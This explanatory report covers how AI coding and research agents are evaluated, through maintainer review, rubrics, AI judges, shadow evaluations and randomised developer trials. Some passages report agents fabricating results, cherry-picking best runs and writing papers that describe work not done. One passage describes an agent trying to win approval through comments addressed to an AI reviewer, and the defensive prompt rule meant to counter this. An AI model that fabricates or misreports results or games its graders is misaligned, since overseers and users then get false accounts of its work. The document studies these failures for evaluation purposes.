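The reviewers also worked without continuous integration, the automatic checks that normally run on every proposed change, because the old versions of the projects no longer supported it. METR told them the submissions had passed tests. It also asked them to ignore missing tests, which made the review more lenient toward the agents, since inadequate tests were the most common fault among the passing solutions in the earlier study.

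Blinding reduces the effect of maintainers' attitudes to AI, which would influence live merge rates. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026) classifies the reasons maintainers gave when they marked contributions as low-quality AI work. Some cited faults in the code or a lack of verification, but others refused AI contributions on principle or gave no reason except that the work looked AI-generated. We learn little about the code from these latter rejections. METR's blinding was imperfect because maintainers may recognise an agent's style. METR also warns that standards may change as agents write and review more code, so the same model could receive a different score in another year.

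Approval doesn't guarantee that a change works, either. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined 30 merged changes that agents wrote to make software faster. Nine produced no significant speedup or made the software slower on the main workload tested. Nearly half changed the program's behaviour on inputs that their tests didn't cover. A maintainer's approval is good evidence that a change is acceptable to the project, but evaluators still need to measure whether it makes the software faster.

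### Rubrics written by maintainers

Reviewing every solution from every new model would take maintainers a lot of time. They can instead write down their standards once, as a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, used this approach for FrontierCode. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes 150 tasks from 36 projects. More than 20 open-source developers worked on the tasks, spending over 40 hours per task.

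The rubric divides criteria into blockers, which a change must meet before a maintainer would merge it, and weaker signals of quality. A solution that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise its score is the weighted share of criteria it meets. Programs check ordinary behaviour, formatting and whether the agent stayed within the relevant files. The grader also runs the agent's own tests on the original, broken code, where they must fail. An AI reviewer judges readability and design.

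In one task, a maintainer blocked a change over a small choice in the code. The agent, Claude Opus 4.8, had to send all of a program's warnings through a new function. For multi-line messages, it used the function for the first line and sent the remaining lines directly to the error output. The user sees the same text either way, but if someone later changes where warnings go, the lines of a single message may end up in different places. Another maintainer might have merged the change and fixed the lines afterwards.

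The author of each rubric tests it by trying to pass with deliberately bad code and then writing a valid solution that differs from the reference. The author also writes four solutions of different quality to see whether the scores separate them. Lu and colleagues report far fewer grading errors than on SWE-bench Pro, but the tasks are private, so outsiders can't easily check this.

In June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 34.3% on the 100 hardest tasks. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 scored 54.6% on version 1.1 and 45.5% on the harder version 2.0, where GPT-6 Astra scored 42.8%. These scores are evidence against the idea that mergeable work stopped improving, but they don't give an exact rate of improvement because the versions differ. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* also lists results, but it takes them from Cognition, so it isn't an independent replication.

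These scores reflect both how often an agent clears every blocker and how much of the available weight it earns when it does, so they aren't merge rates. If an agent clears every blocker on half of the tasks and earns 90% of the available weight on those, it scores 45%. A score of 45.5% therefore means at least 45.5% of attempts cleared the blockers. The tasks are also deliberately hard, so the scores can't be compared directly with METR's results.

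FrontierCode would be easier to interpret with a human baseline like METR's. In 80% of version 2.0's tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project merged, partly because review uncovered faults in the merged change. Some merged human changes might therefore fail the rubric. Grading all of them would show how much stricter the grader is than ordinary review.

Human review takes less time than rubrics for a single study, so rubrics save time only if evaluators use them often. At 40 hours each, rubrics for 100 tasks take 4,000 hours. If a review takes 20 minutes, maintainers could review 12,000 solutions in that time, enough for 24 evaluations with five attempts at each task.

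### AI reviewers and their errors

AI reviewers can apply a rubric to any number of solutions. *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (2026) uses an AI reviewer to rate clarity, design and fit with the project from 0 to 2, where 0 means a fault serious enough to block merging. The reviewer's prompt includes a rule to treat the submitted code and text as evidence, not as instructions. Without this rule, an agent could try to win approval by adding a comment addressed to the reviewer.

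An AI judge that agrees with maintainers about one agent's work may not agree with them about the next version's. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) describes how a fixed judge's errors vary with the version of the agent. Suppose 40% of an old agent's solutions are mergeable, and the judge approves 90% of the mergeable ones and 10% of the rest. The agent scores 42%. If a new agent produces the same share of mergeable solutions, but its bad ones look more convincing and the judge approves 30% of them, it scores 54%, and the apparent 12-point gain comes entirely from the judge's errors.

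Evaluators can correct for this with the same formula as for human reviewers, but they need new values of s and f for each model. They can estimate these by having maintainers review a random sample of the solutions the judge approved and another of those it rejected. Two maintainers should review some of the same solutions, because an AI reviewer can't be expected to agree with them more often than they agree with each other. METR's study doesn't provide the rate of agreement between maintainers, since the two scikit-learn maintainers divided the work.

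*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* also uses an AI adjudicator. It sees the human fix and its tests, which the ordinary judges don't, but not the judges' verdicts or the test result. It may accept solutions that differ from the human one, and it is told to flag tests that demand unspecified details. The adjudicator helps decide whether a solution is correct, but a maintainer still has to judge whether it is good enough to merge.

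If AI reviewers become reliable, companies can also train models to satisfy them. METR suggested in 2025 that this could narrow the gap between passing tests and producing usable work. But as with other automatic graders, this training would make high scores weaker evidence of good work, so it would matter more to have people review a sample of it.

### Testing whether code stays easy to change

Researchers can test whether code is hard to maintain by having someone change it, instead of asking a reviewer to predict the difficulty. In *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) removed the bodies of working functions from existing benchmark tasks and had agents rewrite them. The researchers kept only the rewrites that passed the original tests. The same model then tried to fix the benchmark's issue, once on the agent's code and once on the human code.

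Agents usually did worse on agent-written code than on human-written code. GLM 4.7 had the largest drop, from 45.2% to 32.0% on SWE-bench Pro. Across the four models, the average drop was about 4 points for bug fixes and 8 for restructuring code. There were exceptions, but the clearest one, a 6-point gain for Claude Sonnet 4.5, was a single extra success in 16 tasks. The models may have seen the human-written code in training, which could make that code easier for them to work with.

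Standard complexity measures mostly failed to explain the difference. Changes in how the code checked its inputs and handled errors were better predictors. The structural decline recorded in *SlopCodeBench* (2026) may therefore not be the main reason that agents fail later, though it may still make the code harder for people to read.

Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, tested agents on sequences of three changes from 50 Python projects. The agents' success rate on later tasks was 5.6 percentage points lower when they built on their own earlier work than on the developers' (95% interval 4.1 to 7.2). But two thirds of the agent-built starting points already failed earlier tests. Where the inherited code passed all of those tests and the next task wasn't already solved, agents did 2.7 points better on their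 own code, with an interval from 0.5 points worse to 6.1 better.

Pan and colleagues attribute the harm mainly to bugs that tests could have caught, while Patel and colleagues found harm even after the code had passed its tests. Differences in task size may explain part of the disagreement. Half of the developers' changes in Pan and colleagues' study altered 17 or fewer lines outside the tests, whereas tasks in SWE-bench Pro often span several files. The studies also used different models. Neither study tested whether people find agent-written code harder to change, which would require recruiting many developers.

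Code written by AI agents has needed little extra upkeep in real projects so far. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) followed 26,283 merged pull requests for 90 days and found that code from none of the five coding agents studied needed measurably more follow-up work per changed line than human code. Projects reverted Codex's changes about half as often as human changes, but Devin's about 1.3 times as often. These changes had already passed review, and agents may have received easier tasks, so the comparison can't show how much upkeep their code would need if maintainers stopped reading it.

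## Open-ended research judged by experts

An answer to an open research question is harder to judge than a code change. A maintainer can run the change and compare it with the rest of the project, but someone judging the answer has to decide whether the experiments could settle the question and whether the result is new and worth knowing. Conferences use peer review for this, in which several researchers read a paper and recommend accepting or rejecting it. Developers can test an AI research system by submitting papers it wrote to blind review, where the reviewers don't know who wrote them.

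### AI papers in blind peer review

Sakana AI built the AI Scientist, a system that proposes ideas, runs experiments and writes up the results. In 2025, the company submitted three of the system's papers to a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. One scored above the acceptance threshold. According to *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026), the submission received scores of 6 (weak accept), 7 (accept) and 6, and ranked in the top 45% of submissions. The workshop accepted 70% of submissions. The team withdrew the paper after the review, as agreed beforehand.

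Zochi, a system from the company Intology, passed a harder test when ACL 2025, a leading conference on language processing, accepted its paper into the main proceedings. The paper was about getting language models to break their safety rules over several turns of conversation. However, Kirgis and colleagues note that people helped prepare the manuscript, review it internally and answer the conference's reviewers.

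A single acceptance is weak evidence of quality, because reviewers often disagree about the same paper. The machine-learning conference NeurIPS has measured this disagreement twice. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) describes a 2014 experiment in which the organisers sent 170 of the 1,678 submissions to two separate committees. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023) covers a similar experiment with 10% of the papers in 2021. According to Kirgis and colleagues, the two committees disagreed on about a quarter of decisions, and a second run of the process would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

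Suppose two committees each accept 50 of the same 200 papers, and 25 papers are on both lists. They disagree on 50 papers, a quarter of the total, as at NeurIPS. A paper that one committee accepts has a 50% chance of acceptance by the other, and a paper that one rejects still has about a 17% chance (25 in 150). A developer who submits ten AI papers, each with that 17% chance, would get at least one acceptance 84% of the time (1 − (5/6)¹⁰), if the decisions are independent.

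Acceptances are therefore hard to interpret unless we know how many papers failed. Generating a paper costs little, and developers don't have to disclose their rejections. Sakana AI disclosed that it had submitted three papers, but several team members had read many generated papers to select them, according to the list of contributions in *The AI Scientist-v2* (2025). The result shows that the system could produce an acceptable workshop paper when people selected the submissions, but not how often it could do so.

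Reviewers may also miss faults that only the code and logs would reveal. NDTV's *New Study Claims AI Agents May Be "Skilled" Researchers* reports that Nihar Shah of Carnegie Mellon University and his colleagues tested AI Scientist-v2 and another research system, Agent Laboratory. Both systems fabricated results when experiments went badly. They also ran experiments several times and reported only the best outcome. Shah said this took "a lot of sleuthing" to find, which is more than a busy conference reviewer can do.

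### How a shadow evaluation works

Shadow evaluations give an agent the main question of an unpublished paper and have the paper's authors grade the result as they would a conference submission. Using an unpublished paper avoids contamination, and the graders have already spent months on the question. Shadow evaluations are one kind of open-world evaluation, a term that AI as Normal Technology's *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities* uses for tests on long, messy, real-world tasks. In these evaluations, researchers study a few runs closely instead of scoring many automatically.

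Kirgis and colleagues ran the first shadow evaluations on two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. The papers' authors wrote the questions for the agents without hinting at promising approaches and helped choose budgets large enough for serious work.

The question from the "Personas" paper was whether one could describe a language model's stable patterns of behaviour, such as being formal or cautious, as positions in a "trait space" and control them by changing the model's weights (the numbers it learns in training). The agent had to find a way to shift traits, examine whether they were independent, and test whether shifting them changed behaviour that the agent hadn't trained directly.

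The other paper concerned TabPFN, a model that reads table rows with known answers and then predicts the answers for new rows without further training. If the new rows differ from the old ones, its accuracy can fall without warning. The agent had to design an alarm that would detect such a fall without access to the correct answers, but would not go off for harmless changes in the data. The method also had to depend on something specific to this type of model.

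Both agents used Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, a general-purpose scaffold. Each agent ended up with six days, $3,000 for model use, additional credits for GPUs, a Linux machine and open web access. It could delegate parts of its work to other agents, called subagents, and could check its remaining time and money at any moment.

People intervened three times. They patched a fault in OpenClaw that crashed the agent's sessions. They extended the original five-day deadline by 24 hours because both agents had submitted drafts that their own AI reviewers rated as weak rejects. They also asked for a clearer rewrite because the papers were so hard to read. The last two interventions helped the agents, so they can't explain the poor grades. The patch's effect is less clear, since the agent still lost some of its working memory in each crash. There were 14 crashes in the TabPFN run and five in the Personas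 run.

| Criterion | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (1 to 4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (1 to 4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (1 to 4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (1 to 4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (1 to 6) | 2, reject | 1, strong reject |
| Reviewer's confidence (1 to 5) | 4 | 5 |

David Africa, who reviewed the Personas paper, objected that the agent seemed to have picked its five main traits by hand. Its measure of success was also partly circular. The agent trained models on text typical of a trait and then counted words typical of that trait, so a model could score well by repeating the vocabulary. In the agent's own comparison, changing the weights worked no better than activation steering, an existing method that alters the signals inside a model while it runs. Africa therefore couldn't see what the new approach was for.

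Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the TabPFN paper, criticised its central argument. The agent had tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could work. It then proposed an alarm that Nguyen thought was either an existing method or part of one. The alarm scored 0.76 on artificial changes to the data but only 0.60 on real ones, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

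### From 42 planned hours to five

The Personas agent planned to spend 42 hours on exploration and compare three methods. It finished exploring after five hours, having tried one method, seen some basic positive results, and ignored the other two. Kirgis and colleagues had seen agents cut exploration short in pilot runs and had tried to prevent it by barring the agents from writing for the first 48 hours. The rule didn't solve the problem, and a subagent could waive it by judging the exploration sufficient.

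The agent hoped to show that traits carry over to behaviour it hadn't trained. When an early test found no effect, it dropped this claim and focused on the negative result, which it repeated on models of several sizes. The paper scored 3 out of 10 in its first blind review, by an AI. The agent then ran the stronger experiments the review called for. One gave a rival steering method the same training budget as the agent's own, and the result overturned the paper's main claim.

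The agent reported that it had finished, although it still rated the paper below a weak accept. With the extra 24 hours, it ran a nine-hour test of a new method on three powerful GPUs. The method failed decisively, so the agent recorded the result and stopped. It had spent about $1,130 of its $3,000, according to R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*.

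Many of these steps look reasonable. Dropping a claim after a failed test is good practice if the test was strong enough to detect a real effect, but the agents used small datasets that they had made up or chosen by hand. If a test has only a 30% chance of detecting a real effect, an agent that tests three true hypotheses once each will wrongly drop all three about a third of the time (0.7³ = 34%). Both agents also began with their most ambitious idea, so early rejections left them with weaker ones.

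The TabPFN agent rejected six approaches in its first 14 hours and didn't try another, although it had more than 100 hours left. Instead, it argued that a suitable detector couldn't exist. The rules may have encouraged this, because the agent had to submit a paper and couldn't simply report that it had found nothing.

### What the agents could do, and where they failed

The agents did all the engineering without help, apart from the OpenClaw patch. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and robustness checks, and produced complete papers. The TabPFN agent traced repeated crashes on four rented GPU machines to a missing system directory. It also caught a statistical error after a repeat experiment seemed to reverse its main finding.

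Both reviewers found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas. The Personas agent also had one result that Africa considered significant. Earlier work had found that training a model on a narrow set of harmful answers can make it misbehave much more broadly. The agent found that training only on the style of such answers didn't have this effect.

Kirgis and colleagues found no evidence that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to make their results look better. Subagents invented or misreported results five times, but the main agent caught all five because it had instructions to check their work.

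The failures fell into five groups.

| Failure | What happened |
|---|---|
| Poor judgement of what counts as good research | The agents drew broad conclusions from small or artificial datasets |
| Uncreative responses to problems | They narrowed their claims instead of redesigning weak experiments |
| Ineffective backtracking | They reran and extended experiments but never restarted the project |
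| Poor awareness of resources | They spent less than half of the model budget, and one finished seven hours early |
| Instruction drift | Both papers exceeded the nine-page limit, and only one agent used the paid review it had been given |

A better scaffold could probably fix some of the problems with resources and instructions, since an ordinary program can count pages or restart an agent that stops early. Poor judgement, lack of creativity and failure to backtrack are harder to fix, and hard to tell apart in a log. Some of the study's co-authors think the agents lacked creativity, while others think they failed to reconsider their early conclusions.

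A variant of the memory test in *Beyond Final Scores* could help settle this disagreement. Researchers could stop a run after 14 hours and continue it separately with the original agent, a fresh agent that sees only the question, and a fresh agent that also sees a list of the failed attempts. If the fresh agents found better approaches, the original agent's history was probably limiting it. If all three settled on similar weak ideas, the problem would more likely be a lack of good ideas. The agents in the study could have made a similar fresh start by giving the question to a subagent that didn't know about the failures, but they rarely did.

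### Why good criticism didn't lead to better papers

Each agent could send its drafts to a subagent that saw only the paper and a NeurIPS review form, and could also use three outside AI tools, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, the CMU Paper Reviewer and refine.ink. The subagent never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the same objections as the experts. Like Africa, it criticised the choice of traits in the Personas paper, calling them "the friendliest possible case". It also pointed out that the failure of six hand-designed statistics didn't prove the TabPFN agent's general claim, which was Nguyen's main objection.

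The agents usually responded to such criticism by adding caveats or narrowing their claims. For example, Africa suggested basing the traits on an established set, such as the five broad traits that psychologists use to describe personality. The agent had plenty of money for the new data and experiments this would have required, but it added a caveat instead, which made the paper more honest but not more useful.

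Part of the problem was that the AI reviews listed serious objections among many minor ones, and the agents gave both similar weight. The agents also gave too much weight to the most favourable tool, the Stanford reviewer, which recommended accepting early drafts. Both agents cited this in their final reports, although the other reviewers were far more critical. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) also concludes that the Stanford tool can't be trusted on its own.

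If AI reviewers can recognise good research better than agents can produce it, companies could use their verdicts to train better agents. But two bad papers aren't enough to show that the reviewers have this ability, because a reviewer that rejected everything would have been right both times. We also need to know how often the reviewer rejects good papers. Two papers are also too few to measure how often it rejects bad ones, since a reviewer that catches only 22% of bad papers would catch both about 5% of the time. Reviewing several drafts of the same two papers doesn't help much, because the drafts share most of their faults.

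The subagent's overall ratings were also too lenient. It mostly gave "weak reject" to papers that the experts rejected outright. A simple first check would be to give the same AI reviewers the two human-written papers without the authors' names. If they rejected those too, their rejections of the agents' papers would be much weaker evidence that those papers are poor.

### How much the two rejections show

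Two failures are weak evidence of how often agents would succeed on such questions. An agent with a 78% success rate would fail twice in a row about 5% of the time, so the count alone can't rule out a high rate. The reviews are more informative because both papers had serious faults and neither was close to acceptance. But two questions can't show how well agents would do on other kinds of AI research, such as modestly extending an existing method.

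The reviewers were also co-authors of the evaluation, had already answered the questions in their own way, and knew that an AI had written the papers. Africa remarked that the Personas paper missed the point of his team's own paper, but said he wouldn't put this in a review. This suggests a reviewer's own approach can shape what they look for. Still, the AI reviewers raised many of the same objections without seeing the human papers. Both agents' papers were also too long for NeurIPS, which would have been enough for rejection without review.

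The study has no human comparison, which may be a bigger limitation. The original authors worked on their papers for months, and skilled researchers new to the topic might also fail to write a publishable paper in six days. The TabPFN question may have been especially hard. Nguyen said that, in his experience, the signals the agent tried don't work, so its negative results may have been correct even though its general conclusion didn't follow from them. The study shows that the agents fell well short of a conference standard, but not that they did worse than people would with the same time and budget.

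Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some members of the core team are known for doubting that AI systems will soon improve themselves into runaway superintelligence. They published the expert reviews and asked others to check their interpretation, but they could not release everything because one of the human papers wasn't public yet.

To check whether OpenClaw was to blame, they repeated the TabPFN task with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex. If the agent stopped early, a program had another copy of the model review the paper and then restarted the agent with the review. GPT-5.6 Sol used up its $3,000 budget in just over two days. It spent most of the money testing hypotheses, which left only a few hundred dollars for writing the paper. It improved on the earlier attempt by using a dataset with real changes, but its experiments were still too small and it reported another negative result.

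The repeat makes it less likely that a fault in OpenClaw caused the failures. It also suggests that spending more money wouldn't have been enough, since one model spent too little and the other spent everything too early. But both scaffolds gave the agent nearly the same instructions, which may have contributed to both results. Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese version of a news report in *Nature*, mentions experts who think a stricter scaffold would solve part of the problem. Kirgis and colleagues had asked Claude Fable 5 to improve their scaffold after the pilot runs, but it made sweeping changes based on a single run and didn't fix the main weaknesses.

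### What twelve collaborators expected

Before the experiments, twelve collaborators predicted how the agents would do. They knew the scaffold but not the research questions. Their median estimate was a 30% chance that the authors would rate a paper as at least a weak accept, though one person said 95%.

The two rejections are strong evidence against the 95% forecast, under which they would have had a 1-in-400 chance if the papers were independent. They do little to distinguish between the other forecasts. Two rejections would be 49% likely if each paper had a 30% chance of acceptance, and 81% likely if each had a 10% chance.

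The collaborators' more detailed predictions were partly right. Most expected any failure to come from a lack of creativity or judgement, and ten of the twelve expected shortcuts that a skilled researcher wouldn't take. Both predictions fit the results well. But nine of the eleven who answered a question about specific events expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors, which didn't happen. Seven expected selective reporting. The log analysis found none, although Africa thought the Personas results looked like they came from choices made after the fact.

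### Evidence from newer models

Kirgis and colleagues planned to test more papers with GPT-5.6 Sol, Opus 5 and Fable 5. Members of the team also wanted to run shadow evaluations regularly and work with people who disagree with them, according to AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*. No results from these follow-ups seem to have appeared by early December 2026.

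The closest evidence on newer models comes from *Into the Unknown* (2026), a benchmark with 15 open problems in fields such as quantum computing, plasma physics and materials science. The problems come from ten scientists with ties to US national laboratories. For each problem, the agent receives a published paper with its code and data, and a direction for further research. It has to do the research and write a follow-up paper. The scientists approved criteria for each problem in advance, but an AI judge, GPT-6 Astra, did the grading.

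In *Beyond fabrication* (2026), a judge grades papers produced by AI agents on three checks. The first is integrity, for example whether the numbers match the recorded outputs and the described method matches the code. The second is whether the work is complete, and the third is whether it meets a scientist's standard. Nine agents produced 135 papers. Only 21 passed the integrity check, and none passed all three checks.

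GPT-6 Astra wrote 11 of those 21 papers, GPT-5.6 Sol six and Claude Opus 5.5 four, according to Inc. Russia. Many of the other papers described work that the agent hadn't done, or contained numbers that contradicted its logs. Time didn't seem to be the main constraint. The agents had no time limit, and GPT-6 Astra took a median of only 1.3 hours, while DeepSeek V4 Pro averaged 19.5 hours and did poorly.

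These results suggest that newer agents still struggle with open-ended research, but the pass rates probably make them look worse than a human reviewer would, because a paper must meet every criterion in a check to pass it. A paper with an independent 95% chance of meeting each of 20 criteria would have only a 36% chance of passing. GPT-6 Astra also judged its own papers, which may have helped it come first. Scientists who reviewed the judge's verdicts on scientific quality agreed with them only about two thirds of the time.

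It's also unclear why integrity failures were so common here when the shadow evaluations found little dishonesty. The agents in the shadow evaluations had explicit instructions to check their subagents' work, which may have helped. Or a judge that compares every number with the logs may find small errors that people miss.

More recent models have also fallen short on work closer to AI research. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the institute's standard for its employees.

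### What a larger programme would need

A larger programme would first need a steady supply of unpublished papers. Conferences could help by asking authors at submission whether they would take part, but the agents would have to finish before the papers became public. Published papers are easier to find but bring back the risk of contamination. Kirgis and colleagues mention a similar study in the natural sciences that used published papers.

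The evaluation would also need human controls. The original paper shows what its authors achieved in months of work. For a comparison on equal terms, researchers new to the question could try to answer it with the same six days and computing budget as the agents.

Blind graders would then review the original paper, the agent's paper and the newcomers' paper, all in the same format. Since NeurIPS committees disagree so often, each paper would need several graders. The original authors should still write separate reviews, because they may notice mistakes that others miss.

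Hiding which papers came from an AI could be difficult. *Science or Slop?* (2026) measures breaks in the reasoning that connects a paper's parts, and finds that these measures distinguish AI-generated papers from human ones. Some of these breaks are real faults, so removing them before grading would make the agent's work look better than it is. Organisers could instead ask graders to guess whether an AI or a human wrote each paper. Unusually low scores for human papers that graders attributed to an AI would suggest bias.

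The questions should range from small extensions of known methods to problems as open as the TabPFN one. The easier questions would show where agents begin to fail. Agents would also write some good papers on them, which are needed to test whether AI reviewers can tell good work from bad. To find out which failures matter most, organisers could make one of the choices for some agents, for example by giving them the datasets used in the original paper. If those agents wrote much better papers, poor choice of data would be a major cause of failure.

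Agents don't choose the research question in shadow evaluations or the automatic benchmarks. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) let agents choose their own and had AI reviewers assess the resulting papers. The reviewers rated the papers favourable or borderline for a workshop but low on novelty and generality. Nobody had calibrated these reviewers against human decisions. It would take less work to have experts rank questions from agents and researchers before anyone does the research, without telling the experts which are which.

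The number of questions needed depends on how precise the answer must be. If agents failed ten out of ten questions, their true success rate could still be as high as 26%, using the same 5% standard as before. After 30 failures, the upper limit would be about 10%. At $3,000 each, 30 runs would cost $90,000 in model use. Human controls for all 30 questions would take 1,440 hours, assuming eight-hour days, and cost $216,000 at $150 an hour.

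People would also have to read the logs. The Princeton team and its collaborators spent over a hundred hours on the logs from a handful of runs, so 30 runs might take several hundred hours. AI systems could do much of the reading, but Chen, Rabanser and colleagues caution in *Emerging trends in AI agent evaluation* that such tools make mistakes and need evaluation themselves. As with AI code reviewers, people would still have to check a random sample.

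## Randomised trials of developers with and without AI

Expert review shows how good an agent's work is, but not how much the agent helps its user. A capable agent can still slow its user down if they have to write long instructions, wait for the result and then repair it. A randomised trial measures the overall effect on people by having developers do their own work, with AI on some tasks and without it on others. Researchers compare how long the tasks take, including time spent waiting for the AI and checking its output. They choose at random which tasks get AI, so a large difference in time is unlikely to come from the tasks themselves.

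### METR's trial of early-2025 tools

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial that METR ran with 16 experienced developers. They had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. METR paid them $150 an hour.

Each developer listed real work they wanted to do, such as bug fixes and new features, in tasks of two hours or less. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI, and a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on it. When AI was allowed, they could choose any AI tool or none. Most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. On the other tasks, they could still search the web but couldn't use generative AI. When they finished a task, they submitted a pull request,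 made the changes reviewers asked for, and reported their total working time.

The order of these steps matters. Many field experiments count pull requests or lines of code, and AI can raise both without any more work getting done, for instance if developers split the same change into smaller pieces. In METR's trial, the developers defined each task before they knew whether they could use AI for it. The measure is

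change in time = (average time with AI / average time without AI) − 1

The developers completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI access and 110 without. Tasks took 19% longer with AI access, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%. The raw averages differed by 34%, but the tasks with AI access happened to be slightly harder by the developers' own forecasts, and METR adjusted for this to get the 19% estimate. Since the interval almost reaches zero, the trial is much stronger evidence against a large speed-up than for a slowdown.

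The 19% slowdown is the effect of having access to AI, whether or not developers used it. Screen recordings showed that they didn't use AI in 16.4% of the tasks where they could have. If access made no difference to those tasks, the slowdown on the others was about 23% (19% / 0.836).

METR labelled the recordings by activity to see how developers spent their time. With AI access, they spent a smaller share of it writing code and looking for information. Instead, they wrote prompts, waited for output (4% of their time) and reviewed or cleaned it up (9%). They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. METR considered 20 possible explanations and found evidence for five: developers were too optimistic about AI, they knew their projects very well, the projects were large and complex, the AI was unreliable, and it lacked the unwritten knowledge that developers relied on. The trial was too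 small to separate these causes properly.

The programmer Simon Willison suggested another explanation, that developers were still learning to work with AI. Nate Rush, one of the study's authors, replied that some earlier trials had found speed-ups among people with no more experience with their tools. In METR's data, developers who had used Cursor before slowed down about as much as the others, and developers didn't clearly improve over their first 30 to 50 hours of use. A short learning period therefore probably doesn't explain the slowdown, but the trial can't rule out gains after hundreds of hours of practice.

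The result applies to developers using early-2025 tools on large, mature projects they knew well. Becker and colleagues say that AI could still have greatly sped up work on small new projects or in unfamiliar code, and that later models might help even in the setting they studied.

### The gap between felt and measured speed

Tasks took about 19% longer with AI than without it. Before the trial, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut their time by 20%. Outside experts were even further off, with 34 economists predicting an average saving of 39% and 54 machine-learning experts predicting 38%.

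The developers could tell long tasks from short ones but were wrong about the effect of AI. Their forecasts correlated fairly well with the actual times, at 0.64 for tasks with AI access and 0.59 for tasks without it. One likely reason they misjudged AI's effect is that nobody does the same task twice, so a developer who has used AI can only imagine how long the work would have taken without it. Some developers also said that using AI took less effort, and they may have assumed that easier work was also faster.

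People now report much larger gains. In a survey of 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, METR (2026) found a median reported speed-up of 3 times, or 67% less time. The median reported increase in the value of their work was smaller, between 1.4 and 2 times depending on how METR worded the question. Respondents estimated in retrospect that the increase in value was 1.3 times in March 2025, although METR's trial found a slowdown at around that time. The survey and the trial covered different people and measured different things, so their results don't directly contradict each other.

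METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group in the survey, perhaps because they knew about the trial. METR also looked closely at seven respondents who claimed at least tenfold gains on two or more measures of value. It could see the public output of two, and was confident that both had overstated their gains. Self-reports may still help track changes over time, but only if the size of the error stays roughly the same.

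### The follow-up with newer tools

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. They completed more than 800 tasks in 143 projects. METR again assigned tasks at random, but by then many developers had started using coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex. METR (2026) published the results in February.

| Developers | Change in time with AI access | Confidence interval |
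|---|---|---|
| First trial, all 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, 10 returning | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, 47 new | −4% | −15% to +9% |

We would expect the shift among returning developers if the tools had improved. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says the new data suggest that recent models cause "material acceleration". The estimates alone don't establish this, because both intervals for the second trial include zero. METR also relied on conversations with participants, and it calls the data only very weak evidence about the size of the change. The main problem is that developers had become reluctant to work without AI, which affected who took part and which tasks they submitted.

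### How withheld tasks can hide a speed-up

Any task a developer submitted had a 50% chance of being assigned to the group without AI. Between 30% and 50% of developers told METR that they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One said they avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

Suppose a developer has ten tasks. Eight take 2 hours without AI and 1.8 hours with it. The other two take 20 hours without AI and 2 hours with it.

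| Tasks in the trial | Hours without AI | Hours with AI | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 56 | 18.4 | 67% |
| Only the eight short ones | 16 | 14.4 | 10% |

If the developer withholds the two long tasks, the trial shows a saving of 10% instead of 67%. Those tasks are only a fifth of the total, but they account for 71% of the hours without AI. METR notes that selection seems to affect only a minority of tasks and developers, which limits the bias, but the bias can still be large if those tasks account for most of the hours.

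The result also depends on the method of averaging. In the first trial, METR analysed the logarithm of the time, which gives a 10% saving the same weight on a short task as on a long one. Applied to all ten tasks, this method would give a saving of about 42%, because (0.9⁸ × 0.1²)^(1/10) = 0.58. That is a reasonable estimate of how much AI speeds up a typical task, but it understates how much of the developer's week AI frees up.

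Developers who refused to take part caused a similar problem, since those who rely most on AI were probably the least willing to give it up. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, so some may have refused because of the money.

METR concludes that AI probably saved more time than the trial shows. This is plausible, but it depends on developers knowing which tasks AI speeds up most, and in the first trial they were wrong even about whether it sped them up on average. Selection also affected the first trial. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant describes holding back tasks that felt too important or daunting to risk doing without AI, so the slowdown METR measured in 2025 may also leave out some of the work where AI was most useful.

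### Other problems with timing AI-assisted work

Some developers in the second trial were less likely to finish a task if they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of the tasks assigned without AI. This can bias the result even if developers submit all their tasks. In the example above, suppose developers submit all ten kinds of task but never finish the long ones without AI. The average finished task then takes 2 hours without AI and 1.84 hours with it, an apparent saving of only 8%. Random assignment doesn't prevent this bias, because developers still choose which tasks to finish. Researchers could reduce it by recording the time spent on each abandoned task and treating that as the minimum time the task would have taken.

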